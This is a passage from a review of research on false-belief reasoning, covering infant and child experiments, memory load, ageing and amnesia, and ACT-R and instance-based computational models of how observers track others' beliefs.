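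A much larger collaboration, ManyBabies 2, began with a more basic question, whether toddlers expect someone who knows a fact to act differently from someone who doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched a cartoon game of hide-and-seek in which a chaser enters a tunnel with two exits, and the researchers measured which exit they looked at before the chaser came out. Adults preferred the exit near the hidden character only when the chaser knew where the character was.

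The toddlers, tested in 37 laboratories, looked towards the hidden character whether or not the chaser knew. According to Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), they did so more when the chaser didn't know. She suggests that differences in timing between the two versions, or the demands of the task, might explain this. Unlike the children in Budapest and Copenhagen, these toddlers reliably predicted the chaser's actions in simpler scenes, so their failure here is more informative. But the experiment did not include false beliefs.

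In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, researchers measured the size of infants' pupils, which can increase when they are surprised. Nine-month-olds reacted as if an object were where another person wrongly believed it to be, while 18-month-olds reacted as if it were where they had last seen it go. This fits the idea that young infants are influenced by other people's beliefs before they can keep them separate from their own. However, the 18-month-olds' reaction appeared only in part of the five-second measurement period, not in the average over the whole period.

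Evidence that infants track beliefs prospectively is therefore weaker than it appeared around 2010, although some results, including those of the mirror experiment, remain positive. Researchers also disagree about what a positive result means. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes one simpler explanation, that infants follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something". A three-year-old who used this rule to pass the sunglasses task would still have to revise their idea of what the woman had seen.

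### Asking children what they used to think

The sunglasses task does not include a prior-belief question. The woman's belief never changes after the swap, and the child has to correct a mistake about what she believes now. Psychologists have asked prior-belief questions mainly about children's own beliefs, using versions of the unexpected-contents task such as the sweet tube with a pencil in it. *What Does it Take to Pass the False Belief Task?* (Triona, Masnick and Morris, 2002) describes a version that uses a crayon box with sweets in it. When asked what they had thought was inside, children under four tend to answer "sweets", while older children correctly answer "crayons".

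In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington asked children what they had thought was in a box before they looked inside, and what another child who had not looked would think was in it. Most three-year-olds were wrong about their own earlier belief, and most five-year-olds were right. Children who did well on one question tended to do well on the other, which suggests that both are hard partly for the same reason. Children can predict what someone else will think without remembering a past belief, so forgetting cannot fully explain the errors. Gopnik and Astington took the results as evidence that younger children do not yet understand how the same object can be represented in different ways. But children did worse on the question about their own past belief, so recalling it may add a further difficulty.

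Peter Mitchell and Hazel Lacohée found in 1991 that a reminder could help three-year-olds recall an earlier false belief. The children chose a picture of what they thought was in a sweet tube and posted it in a box, out of sight. After they learned what was really in the tube, the experimenter asked what they had thought was in it when they posted the picture. They were more likely to answer correctly than children who had posted an unrelated picture. Norman Freeman and Lacohée argued in a 1995 follow-up that three-year-olds have some understanding of their own false beliefs that the usual question does not reveal.

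If three-year-olds had no concept of a false belief, a reminder should not help them report one. The benefit of posting a picture therefore suggests that they sometimes have the concept but cannot retrieve the belief, perhaps because what they now know about the tube is more salient. But a child could name what was in the picture without remembering having believed anything, and the experimenter's question makes this easier by mentioning the posting. The condition with an unrelated picture shows that posting something is not enough. It does not fully separate memory for the picture from memory for the belief, however, because naming the unrelated picture would be an obviously strange answer.

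Correct answers to the standard question are ambiguous too. Triona and colleagues built a computer simulation that stores no beliefs but still answers "crayons", by using general knowledge about crayon boxes without using what it has learned about this one. A child could do the same, so a correct answer does not show that she remembers what she thought. A plain box would test memory better, because each child would have to guess the contents and could not later reconstruct the guess from the packaging.

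A child who remembers her own guess might still not remember someone else's, because she would first have had to infer that person's belief and store it. The question about another child in the 1988 experiment does not test this, because that child has not yet looked in the box, so there is no earlier belief to recover.

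## Memory load, ageing and amnesia in adults

Memory could limit adults' reasoning about beliefs in two ways. They may forget part of the story, such as whether Sally was in the room when Anne moved the marble. Or they may remember the story but have too little working memory to work out what Sally believes and keep it in mind. Forgetting the story would also make them worse at answering questions that have nothing to do with minds, so we would learn little from it about belief reasoning.

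### Following a story while doing something else

Researchers can test the role of working memory by giving people a second task while they follow the story. The experimenter decides who does the second task and when, so if accuracy drops, the second task must have caused it.

In 2007, Newton and de Villiers found that adults made more mistakes about a false belief while repeating speech aloud as they heard it (verbal shadowing) than while tapping out rhythms. They concluded that adults need language to reason about false beliefs. In *Matched False-Belief Performance During Verbal and Nonverbal Interference* (2012), Dungan and Saxe suspected that the speech task had used more working memory than the tapping task. The two tasks had interfered equally with recognising faces, but recognising faces takes much less spatial memory than following an object from box to box.

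Dungan and Saxe's first experiment, with 72 students, added a faster rhythm for tapping. Students did worse with the fast rhythm than with the slow one, and about as badly as they did while shadowing speech. For the second experiment, Dungan and Saxe adjusted the tapping and shadowing tasks until they were equally disruptive. Fourteen people had to reproduce sequences of squares that flashed on a grid. They managed an average of 5.9 squares with no other task, 4.8 while tapping and 4.7 while shadowing.

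Another 72 students then watched three short animations, one while tapping, one while shadowing and one with no second task. In each, a mouse hides cheese in one of three buckets, and a cat moves it to another bucket and then to the last one. The mouse sees both moves, only the first, or neither. Students had to choose the bucket the mouse would go to. Both tasks lowered accuracy, with no significant difference between them (p > 0.5). With only three animations per student, the comparison is too imprecise to show that the tasks were equally harmful. But the result removes the main reason for thinking that students did worse specifically because they couldn't use language.

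When the mouse had a false belief, more than 80% of the wrong answers named the bucket that now held the cheese. Guessing would have divided the wrong answers evenly between two buckets. Most of the students who failed had therefore followed the cheese through both moves, but they could still have forgotten another part of the story, whether the mouse was watching.

There are two other reasons for caution. Students got 25% of the false-belief animations wrong even with no second task. Dungan and Saxe suggest that some of them had not realised that the mouse's belief mattered. If so, a second task might make its relevance harder to notice without affecting the reasoning itself. The second task also ran from before the animation until after the answer, so it could have disrupted working out what the mouse believed, keeping that in mind or using it to answer. An experimenter could separate these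 possibilities by imposing the load only between the last event and the question.

### Older adults

McKinnon and Moscovitch (2007) found that older adults did worse than younger adults on second-order false beliefs, but found no age difference on first-order ones, according to Bernstein, Thornton and Sommerville's *Theory of Mind Through the Ages* (2011). To explain the age effect, they gave young adults the same kinds of problem along with a second task that loaded working memory, and the young adults' performance fell too.

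According to Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, young adults did worse on second-order than on first-order problems while also doing a 2-back task, in which people judge whether each item in a series matches the one two places earlier. Those who worked on second-order problems without this memory load showed no such loss.

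McKinnon and Moscovitch concluded that working memory accounts for the age difference. Bernstein and colleagues object that the evidence is indirect, because only young adults did the second task. A load made young adults perform like older ones, but older adults may do badly for another reason. In a 2006 study by German and Hehman, older adults also had more trouble with stories about false beliefs. Their difficulty was more closely related to slower processing and weaker inhibition (the ability to suppress a response or a distracting thought) than to working memory.

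Forgetting the story doesn't seem to fully explain older people's difficulty either. *What Was His Name, Again?* (Colombo, Bremer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Maylor and colleagues in which people aged about 19, 67 and 81 had to explain the lies, jokes and sarcasm in short stories. Older people still did worse when they did not have to remember the details.

Bernstein and colleagues gave the sandbox task to 37 younger, 20 middle-aged and 37 older adults. The middle-aged and older groups showed more bias towards the buried object's new location than the younger group. The difference did not depend on participants' scores for language, memory, processing speed or executive function (the abilities that control attention and action).

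This age difference appeared in a first-order task, where McKinnon and Moscovitch had found none, perhaps because the sandbox task is more sensitive to small errors. But statistical adjustment can only remove the influence of what the memory tests measured, and those tests may miss differences in how well people remember a place in the sand. In the earlier sandbox experiments, answers shifted just as far for an out-of-date film as for a belief, so the age difference may not be specific to reasoning about minds.

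Studies of Alzheimer's disease show a similar contrast between first-order and second-order tasks. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* describes two in which patients did poorly on second-order false-belief stories. In one, the patients who failed had more severe general cognitive problems than those who passed, and the researchers acknowledged that the stories were long and complicated. In the other, patients did badly on the second-order stories but not on the other theory-of-mind tests.

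### Remembering who did what

If people answer questions about long stories wrongly because they forget the stories, helping them remember should make their answers more accurate. Colombo and colleagues tested this with a story from an earlier study.

1. Mark puts his ball in a box and goes to the kitchen. His brothers, James and Luke, see him do it.
2. James plays with the ball, puts it in the closet and leaves the room.
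3. Luke kicks the ball, and it drops behind a wardrobe.
4. James meets Mark in the hallway and tells him that the ball is in the closet.
5. James and Mark come back. Luke signals to Mark that the ball is behind the wardrobe, but James misses the signal.

In a second-order question, participants say where Luke thinks James will look. The answer is the closet, because James put the ball there and Luke knows that James has missed everything since. In a third-order question, they say where Luke thinks that James thinks Mark will look. The answer is the box, because Luke does not know what James said in the hallway. Mark's own belief changes twice, from the box to the closet to the wardrobe, but all the questions concern the end of the story. The experiment therefore tests whether people can keep different characters' beliefs separate, not whether they can recall a belief that a character has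 given up.

Of 90 students, 30 read the story, 30 watched a video of it twice, and 30 learned the brothers' names before watching the video twice. Learning the names helped students remember the story. Those who had learned them correctly answered nearly all of nine questions about who did what, while readers answered only a little over half. But the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on the belief questions. Across all groups, 67% of students answered the second-order question correctly, and 36% answered at least one of two third-order questions correctly. Students guessing at random among the three hiding places would have done about as well or better on the third-order questions.

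The training did change how students justified their answers. Colombo and colleagues counted how many students mentioned a mental state ("he did not know that the ball had moved") and not just an event ("he put the ball there"). For the second-order question, 7% of readers mentioned a mental state, compared with 20% of those who only watched the video and 40% of those who had also learned the names. There was no such difference for the third-order questions.

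A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, suggested that the improvement came from better memory for the story. The indirect effect through memory was 0.36 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.64), and the training had no significant effect apart from this one.

The researchers assigned students to groups at random, so the better justifications can be attributed to the training. The role of memory is less certain, because the researchers did not vary it separately from the training. Knowing the names might have helped students both remember the events and explain their reasoning. Someone who says "he put the ball there" may also have thought about the character's belief without mentioning it. Students who mentioned mental states were not significantly more likely to be right (r = 0.16).

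The accuracy result suggests that forgetting the story is not the main obstacle. But with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### Beliefs inside beliefs

Another approach is to test whether people with better working memory do better on more deeply nested beliefs. The brothers' story comes from *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015), which tested 110 people in three age groups. Participants also did the Imposing Memory Task, in which they hear about complicated social situations and choose between statements about what the characters think. The statements go up to the fifth level, roughly "John thought that Pamela thought that he wanted her to find out what Sara wanted."

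Participants were nearly perfect at the first two levels of the Imposing Memory Task (99% and 97%) and somewhat worse at the next three (84% to 87%). Their total scores correlated weakly with working memory (r = 0.25, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores). Valle and colleagues measured working memory with a listening span test, in which people judge whether sentences are true while remembering the last word of each. They report no such correlation for the third-order questions about the brothers, and the averages for the three age groups do not suggest one.

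| Average age | Working memory (out of 40) | Third-order belief score (out of 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32.8 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 35.7 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 33.2 | 0.74 |

The 18-year-olds had the best working memory but the lowest scores on the belief questions. The oldest group scored highest on these questions even after Valle and colleagues controlled for working memory and verbal comprehension, although this group had only 20 people. Working memory alone therefore can't explain why some people handle third-order beliefs better than others.

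The clearest correlation between memory and second-order reasoning comes from children. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge tested 89 Turkish children with two second-order stories and two memory tests. Among those aged four to six, correct second-order answers correlated with scores on a listening span test (r = 0.51), but not significantly with scores on a simpler test of repeating lists of words (r = 0.15). However, only 9 of the 41 children in this younger group scored above zero on the listening span test, so the listening span correlation depends heavily on a few children.

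Arslan and colleagues explain the difference between the tests by a serial processing bottleneck. To answer the second-order question about Murat's chocolate, a child has to reason in steps: Murat knows where the chocolate is now, Ayla doesn't know that he knows, she knows where he first put it, and so she expects him to look there. If working memory can hold only one intermediate result at a time, the child has to store each one elsewhere and retrieve it later, and may forget it or retrieve the wrong one. Practice would combine the steps into a single rule and remove most of these opportunities for error. The listening span test also requires people to store one thing while processing another, whereas repeating a list does not.

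The account explains why nesting should be hard even for someone who remembers the story perfectly. The correlation is weaker evidence for this account than a load experiment would be, because children who do well on a difficult memory test may also be better at paying attention, understanding complicated sentences or suppressing a tempting answer. The Turkish version of the test also required suppression, because children who had just said "no" to a false sentence had to repeat its verb without making it negative.

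### People who cannot remember their own past

Researchers can study people with amnesia to test whether a kind of memory is necessary for reasoning about beliefs. If someone who has lost that kind of memory still reasons normally, it isn't necessary for the problems tested, though healthy people may still use it to solve them.

York University's *People with severe memory loss still sensitive to others* (2007) describes the idea that we make sense of other people's thoughts by drawing on episodic memories of our own lives. In the best-known study of this idea, *Theory of Mind Is Independent of Episodic Memory*, Rosenbaum, Stuss and colleagues (2007) tested two people with severely impaired episodic memory. Their scores on a set of theory-of-mind tests were indistinguishable from those of healthy people.

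The tests included stories about false beliefs, stories in which someone unknowingly says something hurtful, and photographs of people's eyes from which participants judged what the person was thinking or feeling. None of these tests requires participants to remember their own past.

These tests also put little strain on memory for what another person believed. In the eyes test, the participant looks at a photograph while choosing the answer, so there is no story to remember. The false-belief questions ask what a character thinks when the story ends, and Rosenbaum and colleagues describe theory of mind as inferring people's "current mental states". Participants who can look back at the text don't need to remember it. Because the stories are only a few sentences long, other participants may be able to keep the essentials in working memory, which amnesia often spares.

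The case of a woman known as H.C. shows why the length of the delay matters. Her hippocampus, a brain structure important for forming new memories, was damaged shortly after birth, so her episodic memory did not develop normally. On a standard test of recall for short stories, where the average score is 10, she scored 4 straight after hearing them and 1 after a delay. Yet in a study by some of the same researchers, she answered questions about first-order and second-order false-belief stories perfectly or almost perfectly.

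H.C. developed theory of mind without episodic memory, which also answers a possible objection to the 2007 study. Both participants in that study lost their episodic memory as adults, so they might have needed it earlier to develop theory of mind. *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* (Rabin, Carson and colleagues, 2013) suggests that people with amnesia pass theory of mind tests by using semantic memory, their general knowledge of how people think and feel.

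General knowledge may be less useful for thinking about a particular friend. To test this, Rabin and colleagues showed H.C. and 18 healthy women photographs of their relatives and close friends at events the participants had not attended, and of strangers at similar events. For each photograph, participants had to imagine what was happening and what one of the people was thinking and feeling. They described the events in an interview afterwards, and the researchers counted details that went beyond what the photograph showed.

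H.C. gave as many of these details as the other women when she imagined strangers' experiences, but significantly fewer when she imagined those of people she knew. She also gave fewer when she described events from her own life. Rabin and colleagues conclude that episodic memory may be important for imagining the experiences of people we know. H.C. could have forgotten some of what she imagined before she described it, but that should have affected her descriptions of strangers' experiences as well.

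The experiment concerns one person and measured how richly she imagined an event. There was no correct answer about what her friends had thought, so she may have been as accurate as the other women. Even so, the result suggests that passing tests about fictional characters does not guarantee normal reasoning about familiar people.

Familiar people are also the ones whose beliefs we most often have to track over days or weeks. For example, before mentioning a wedding to a friend, a speaker may need to remember whether she has already told him about it. If she has amnesia and has forgotten that conversation, she could repeat the news even though she fully understands that her friend has knowledge of his own. She would lack the evidence she needs to work out what he knows, whereas standard tests supply that evidence just before the question.

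Asking about a prior belief after a delay would be a more demanding test. An experimenter could tell a person with amnesia that Sally first thought the marble was in the basket and then learned that it was in the box, wait half an hour, and ask what Sally thought at first. A person who failed might have forgotten the whole story, so the experimenter would also have to ask where the marble was at first. Failure would suggest a special problem with beliefs only if the earlier belief was harder to recall than the earlier location.

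## Simulations built on human memory

An observer who tries to recall Sally's earlier belief may retrieve the belief that replaced it. Predicting how often this happens requires a theory of how memories fade and compete. Several models of false-belief reasoning use the theory built into ACT-R, a general computer simulation of human thinking developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues. The same program has simulated how people learn lists, understand sentences and identify aircraft on a radar screen. A modeller adds the knowledge a particular task requires, then runs the program to see its answers and simulated response times.

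### Facts, rules and activation

ACT-R stores facts separately from rules. A fact might be that Sally put the marble in the basket. A rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, as in "if someone asks where an object is, then retrieve the last place you saw it". Only one rule can operate at a time. When several rules match the situation, the program adds random noise to each rule's utility, a running estimate of how well the rule has worked, and picks the rule with the highest result.

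Each fact has an activation, a number that sets how easily the program can retrieve it. The main part of this number depends on how often and how recently the person has used the memory:

B = ln Σ tⱼ^(−d)

Here tⱼ is the time in seconds since the jth occasion on which the person stored or used the memory, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. With that value, each occasion contributes 1/√tⱼ, and B is the natural logarithm of the total. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, shows that this formula matches the shape of forgetting in Hermann Ebbinghaus's classic experiments with nonsense syllables. After 20 minutes, relearning a list took 58% less effort than learning it the first time. The saving fell to 34% after a day and 21% after a month, so most of the loss came early.

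In a hypothetical example, an observer stored "Sally thinks basket" 10 seconds ago and "Sally thinks box" 2 seconds ago.

| Memory | Seconds since each use | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Basket" | 10 | ln(1/√10) = −1.15 |
| "Box" | 2 | ln(1/√2) = −0.35 |
| "Basket", if the observer also rehearsed it once | 10 and 4 | ln(1/√10 + 1/√4) = −0.20 |

*Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* (Nguyen and Gonzalez, 2020) gives the chance of retrieving a memory with activation A as e^(A/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the competing memories, where τ is the noise s multiplied by √2. With s = 0.4, the observer retrieves "box" about 81% of the time. After a single rehearsal of "basket", the observer retrieves "basket" about 56% of the time.

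The old belief has not faded much in this example. ACT-R can retrieve a memory only if its activation, including noise, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of −2, the observer could retrieve "basket" about 89% of the time if nothing competed with it. Most of the failures would therefore come from interference.

The wording of a question can also change the outcome, because its cues add activation to the memories they are linked to. In the standard settings, a cue linked to only one memory adds 2 points divided by the number of cues. Suppose the observer uses two cues, "Sally" and "before Anne spoke". The name raises both beliefs equally, but if the phrase is linked only to "basket", it raises that belief by 1 point. The observer then retrieves "basket" about 59% of the time without having rehearsed it. A modeller who assumes that people store beliefs with a link to the period when they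 were held will therefore predict much more accurate answers to prior-belief questions than one who does not.

In ACT-R, the more memories a cue is linked to, the less it helps retrieve each one, which represents one kind of interference. Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, tested this against an experiment in which people practised recognising sentences about a person in a place, such as a hippie in a park. People took longer when the same person or place had appeared in three sentences rather than one, and they became faster with practice.

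ACT-R predicts retrieval time as F × e^(−A), where A is activation and F converts the result into milliseconds. Anderson and colleagues estimated only two numbers from the data, 890 milliseconds for F and 597 milliseconds for reading and responding, and the predicted times correlated with the observed ones at 0.986. People in these tests retrieved facts they had learned for themselves, so applying the equation to beliefs they attribute to others is an extrapolation. In the Sally example, it predicts that "basket" takes 2.2 times as long to retrieve as "box".

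### Passing the task without any beliefs

The 2002 simulation by Triona and colleagues, which passes the crayon-box task without storing any beliefs, is an ACT-R model with five rules:

- Name what this kind of box usually contains (for a control question).
- Record what this particular box contains (for the other control question).
- When asked what you used to think, name the usual contents and ignore what you know about this box.
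- When asked what you used to think, report the actual contents.
- Stop after answering.

The two rules for the question about the earlier belief compete. Which one the program uses depends on q, its estimate of the probability that a rule will achieve its goal. Triona and colleagues varied q by hand. As they increased q for the correct rule relative to the incorrect one, the proportion of correct answers rose much as it does with age in children.

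Triona and colleagues suggest that older children have a higher q because they have had more experience with such questions. But the model does not learn from experience, so its match with children's results does not help explain why children improve. The model makes one new prediction, that correct answers should take 500 milliseconds longer than incorrect ones, but Triona and colleagues reported no response times from children to test it.

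### Recording who saw what

The model in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2010) processes a simulated version of the Sally story and responds as follows.

1. It stores each event along with who saw it.
2. When asked where Sally thinks the marble is, it retrieves the most active location, which is usually the box, where the marble really is.
3. It checks whether Sally knows about that location and finds that she does not.
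4. It selects the most active location that she does know about, the basket.

Predicting what Sally will do can require a further step. In one version of the story, a kitten crawls from one box to another while Sally is away. She wants to put a piece of fish under the box without the kitten. Because she still thinks the kitten is in the first box, she should choose the second, where it really is. The model starts a copy of itself, gives it Sally's belief and goal, and uses the copy's decision as its prediction. Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues had already used this method, in which an agent uses its own knowledge and abilities as a model of someone else's, in *“Like-Me” Simulation as an Effective and Cognitively Plausible Basis for Social Robotics* (2009).

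The model learns from reward and punishment to check what Sally knows, but Hiatt and Trafton also added two settings to ACT-R that represent the maturing brain. One controls how often the model can select between beliefs at all. They set it to 50% at age two and raised it by hand to 80% at 44 months and 95% at 68 months. They also chose how many practice trials count as a year of experience after comparing the model's results with children's.

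The second setting determines whether the model can run a simulation of a given size. In an experiment with children aged about four and three-quarters, only 25% correctly said where Sally would try to put the fish, but 71% were correct when asked where she would *first* try to put it. Hiatt and Trafton reproduced this gap by giving the standard question a simulation size of 3 and the easier one a size of 1. They acknowledge that the size of 3 is ad hoc and that other settings might fit as well.

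Hiatt and Trafton also compare their model with a meta-analysis of false-belief experiments. A statistical model based on age alone accounted for 39% of the variation in children's results and 51% of the variation in the simulated results. They treat the higher figure as a strength, but it only measures how closely the simulated scores follow a trend with age. Simulated scores can easily follow such a trend more closely than real children's scores do, and this does not show that the model predicts children's scores more accurately.

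In this model, a question about reality needs one retrieval, a question about a true belief also needs a check, and a question about a false belief needs a check and a second retrieval. The extra time for belief questions should therefore be greater when the belief is false, a prediction that Hiatt and Trafton did not test. O'Connor and colleagues looked for this interaction in their mouse-tracking experiments with adults and did not find it. Adults may have learned a faster method than the one the model uses, but the result counts against the idea that people always retrieve the true location first.

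*Modeling Developmental Transitions in Reasoning about False Beliefs of Others* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2013) criticizes both earlier ACT-R models mainly for producing development by changing a setting. *Modeling the Development of Theory of Mind* (Hiatt and Trafton, 2014) replies that the 2010 model can also perform second-order tasks. This makes the model more general, but it doesn't answer the objection about how the model develops.

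### Two ways to learn from a wrong answer

Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, wanted their models to improve without any added settings for age. They asked why children who understand one person's false belief still fail the chocolate story, in which Ayla doesn't know that Murat saw her move his chocolate. Both of their models start with five facts from the story in memory:

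- Murat put the chocolate in the drawer at time 1.
- Ayla put it in the toy box at time 2.
- Murat saw Ayla at time 2.
- Ayla did not see Murat at time 2.
- The mother put it in the TV stand at time 3.

The models can use any of three strategies to answer the question "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?", and they carry out each one without mistakes.

| Strategy | How the model reaches an answer | Answer |
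|---|---|---|
| Report reality (zero-order) | Find the latest location | TV stand |
| Report Murat's belief (first-order) | Murat missed the last move, so go back to the latest one he saw | Toy box |
| Report what Ayla thinks Murat believes (second-order) | Ayla does not know that he saw her, so go back to where he put the chocolate himself | Drawer (correct) |

Because the mother moves the chocolate, the two wrong strategies lead to different answers.

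The instance-based learning model makes decisions by retrieving past experiences from memory. Here, those experiences are strategies, and the model uses whichever is most active. It starts with only one, "report reality", whose high activation represents years of use. After a wrong answer, the model attributes the strategy it has just used to another person and stores the result as a new memory. "Report reality" becomes "report what Murat thinks is real". The old strategy is still more active at first, so the model repeats its mistake. Each repetition stores the new strategy again, until it becomes more active than the old one. The new strategy is also wrong, so the model eventually moves on to reporting what Ayla thinks Murat believes.

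The reinforcement learning model treats strategies as rules. It has all three from the start, with utilities of 100 for reporting reality, 25 for Murat's belief and 5 for Ayla's belief about Murat. After each answer, the utility of the rule changes as follows:

new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility)

The reward is 20 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ACT-R's default learning rate (α) of 0.2, one wrong answer lowers the utility of reporting reality from 100 to 80, and six lower it to about 26, level with the utility of reporting Murat's belief. After that, whichever rule the model uses loses utility, so their utilities stay close and the choice between them depends on noise.

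Arslan and colleagues simulated 100 children, who each answered the question 100 times. With instance-based learning, Murat's belief became the most common answer by about the 12th attempt, and the correct answer caught up with it at about the 26th. With reinforcement learning, the model switched between the two wrong answers until about the 30th attempt, when the correct one became more common than both. By about the 50th attempt, both models always answered correctly.

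These patterns lead to different predictions for five-year-olds. Children of this age can already handle one person's false belief, so the instance-based model predicts that they are past the stage of reporting reality and that their mistakes will be to report Murat's belief. The reinforcement learning model gives no reason to expect one mistake to be much more common than the other.

### The test with 72 children

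To compare the predictions, Arslan and colleagues analysed answers from Dutch five- and six-year-olds. Each child answered one question about a story with three locations, like the one about the chocolate, and one about a story with three goals. In one three-goal story, Myrthe tells her brother Ruben that she is going to buy chocolate-chip cookies. Their mother tells him that the sale has only apple pies. Myrthe actually buys muffins, and a mailman asks her what Ruben thinks she bought. The correct answer is "cookies", because Myrthe does not know what their mother said. "Apple pie" is what Ruben actually believes, and "muffins" is what Myrthe really bought.

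The 72 children in the analysis answered 17% of the questions correctly. Of their wrong answers, 65% reported the other character's belief, 29% reported reality, and 6% were "I don't know". The researchers were interested in errors, so they left out seven children who answered both questions correctly. Including those children would raise the proportion of correct answers to about 25% but would not change the errors.

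The result favours the instance-based model, but less clearly than a successful advance prediction might suggest. In its main simulation, the model predicted no reality answers from children with enough experience of one person's false beliefs. Arslan and colleagues suggest that distraction or limits on working memory caused the other 29%, and note that a different noise setting would also change the predicted percentages. Earlier studies had found both patterns. In a 2008 study of seven-year-olds, 32% of all answers reported the character's belief and none reported reality. In preliminary results from a 2014 study of five- and six-year-olds in low-income preschools, about 20% reported the belief and 60% reported reality. Arslan and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the children's backgrounds, since their participants attended a high-performing school in a mostly upper-middle-class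 area, but they didn't test this explanation.

The order of the questions might also have produced the result. The experimenter asked where Murat will look before asking where Ayla thinks he will look. A child who had just said "toy box" would have a highly active memory of that answer and might repeat it. Arslan and colleagues reply that this order did not stop most children from reporting reality in the 2014 study, and that children would usually report Murat's belief even if another question came in between. Changing the order would test this explanation directly.

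In both example stories, the correct answer is also what the boy used to believe. Ayla doesn't know that Murat learned about the toy box, so she still attributes his old belief to him. A child who answers "toy box" has given Murat's latest belief instead of his earlier one. A recency effect doesn't explain this error, because the most recent location in the story is the TV stand, and children who simply favoured the latest event would have reported that real location.

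### Does feedback matter?

Both models learn only from feedback, and both predict that hearing "Wrong" is enough for a five-year-old to improve. The instance-based model should also benefit from explanations because it revises its strategy explicitly, but the reinforcement learning model can't use them. In preliminary results from a training study, children who received explanations improved more, which seemed to support the instance-based model.

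The published study, *Accelerating the Development of Second‐Order False Belief Reasoning* (Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2018), is less favourable. In it, 106 five-year-olds received feedback with an explanation, feedback without one, no feedback, or an unrelated control activity. All three groups that practised second-order stories improved, including the one without feedback, and the improvement was still present four months after the first test. *The promotion of mature theory of mind skills in educational settings*, a 2023 review, concludes from this study that the type of feedback was not crucial.

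Arslan and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that five-year-olds fail because they lack experience, which was the general idea behind their models. But neither model, as described in 2017, would improve without feedback that its answer was wrong. The training also asked children to explain their answers, so they may have noticed their own mistakes. A model of this process would need a way to judge an answer without feedback.

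Experience might also come from tasks that have nothing to do with beliefs. The doctoral thesis *A computational cognitive modeling approach* (Arslan, 2017) includes models in which skills transfer to false-belief tasks from working-memory exercises and from a card-sorting game. One of them predicts that practice with working-memory tasks could help children begin to pass first-order false-belief tasks. Training children on working-memory tasks and then testing them on false beliefs would show whether the skills transfer.

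### An observer that learns from examples

In ACT-R models of the Sally and chocolate stories, the modeller writes the rules for working out a belief. In *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) describe an observer that instead learns to predict an agent by watching it. The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects, one of which it prefers. The observer has to infer this preference from the agent's movements.

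Each memory, or instance, records the agent's square, the direction it moved and the outcome. To predict the next move, the observer weights the stored outcomes for each direction by their chance of retrieval, adds them up, and chooses the direction with the highest total. The weights come from the activation formula, with d = 0.5 and noise of 0.25.

For example, suppose the observer has two memories of the agent moving left from a square. The move led to a reward of 1 two time steps ago and a reward of 0 ten steps ago. The recent memory has a weight of about 91%, so the predicted value of moving left is about 0.91. If the two rewards were swapped, it would be about 0.09, so the model shows a strong recency effect.

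Nguyen and Gonzalez tested the observer on 100 agents in new grids. In simple grids, where the preferred object was not much further away than another, the observer predicted the first move correctly 55% of the time and the chosen object 60% of the time. In complex grids, where another object was much closer, these figures fell to 34% and 35%. Random guessing would give 25% for both.

They then gave a similar task to 198 people, who watched 20 journeys and made predictions for six new grids. People were also less accurate in complex grids than in simple ones, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of difficulty. Nguyen and Gonzalez used default memory settings rather than fitting them to people's answers, so this was a more demanding test than matching a known age trend. However, the observer had 500 episodes to learn from, and because the researchers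 compared average accuracy, the model and the participants could have made different mistakes. People's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their scores on false-belief questions or other tests of theory of mind, so predicting an agent's path may depend mostly on other abilities.

In the false-belief test, an agent that preferred the blue object first had to visit a star elsewhere in the grid. While it was on its way, the researchers sometimes shuffled the four objects. If this happened within two squares of the agent, it saw the change and could go to the blue object's new location. Otherwise, it should return to the old one. The observer knew about every shuffle and had to predict where the agent would go.

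For agents that learned from experience, the observer correctly predicted that the shuffle would change an agent's route when the agent could see it, but not when it was too far away to see. But during training, the researchers had given the observer the distance between the agent and the shuffle, and it had recorded how often agents returned to the original location at each distance. It could then make the correct prediction from a pattern such as "agents go back when the change is far away", without representing what an agent believed.

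The observer's mistakes support this interpretation. Some of the agents it watched moved at random, so they seldom went back to the original location, even when they had not seen the shuffle. The observer predicted their behaviour as if they had seen the shuffle. An observer that reasoned about what each agent could see would not have made this mistake.

Nguyen and Gonzalez did not give people the grid version of the false-belief test, so their human data support the model's predictions about moves and goals but not those about false beliefs.

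### A belief's history

The evidence is uneven when judged by how much each model predicted. Anderson and colleagues distinguish prediction from "postdiction", which is fitting a model to data that already exist. They add that modellers also have freedom in choosing facts and rules, even when they leave every numerical setting at its default.

| Model | What it stores | What the researchers chose or fitted | What it predicted before they collected the data |
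|---|---|---|---|
| Triona and colleagues | What such boxes usually contain and what this one contains | How often each rule should succeed | Correct answers take 500 ms longer (not tested) |
| Hiatt and Trafton | Events and who saw them | How abilities grow with age; how much practice equals a year | No result that they tested with new data |
| Arslan and colleagues, instance-based | Events, when they happened and who saw them; strategies | Starting activation, noise and threshold | Which mistake five-year-olds make most often |
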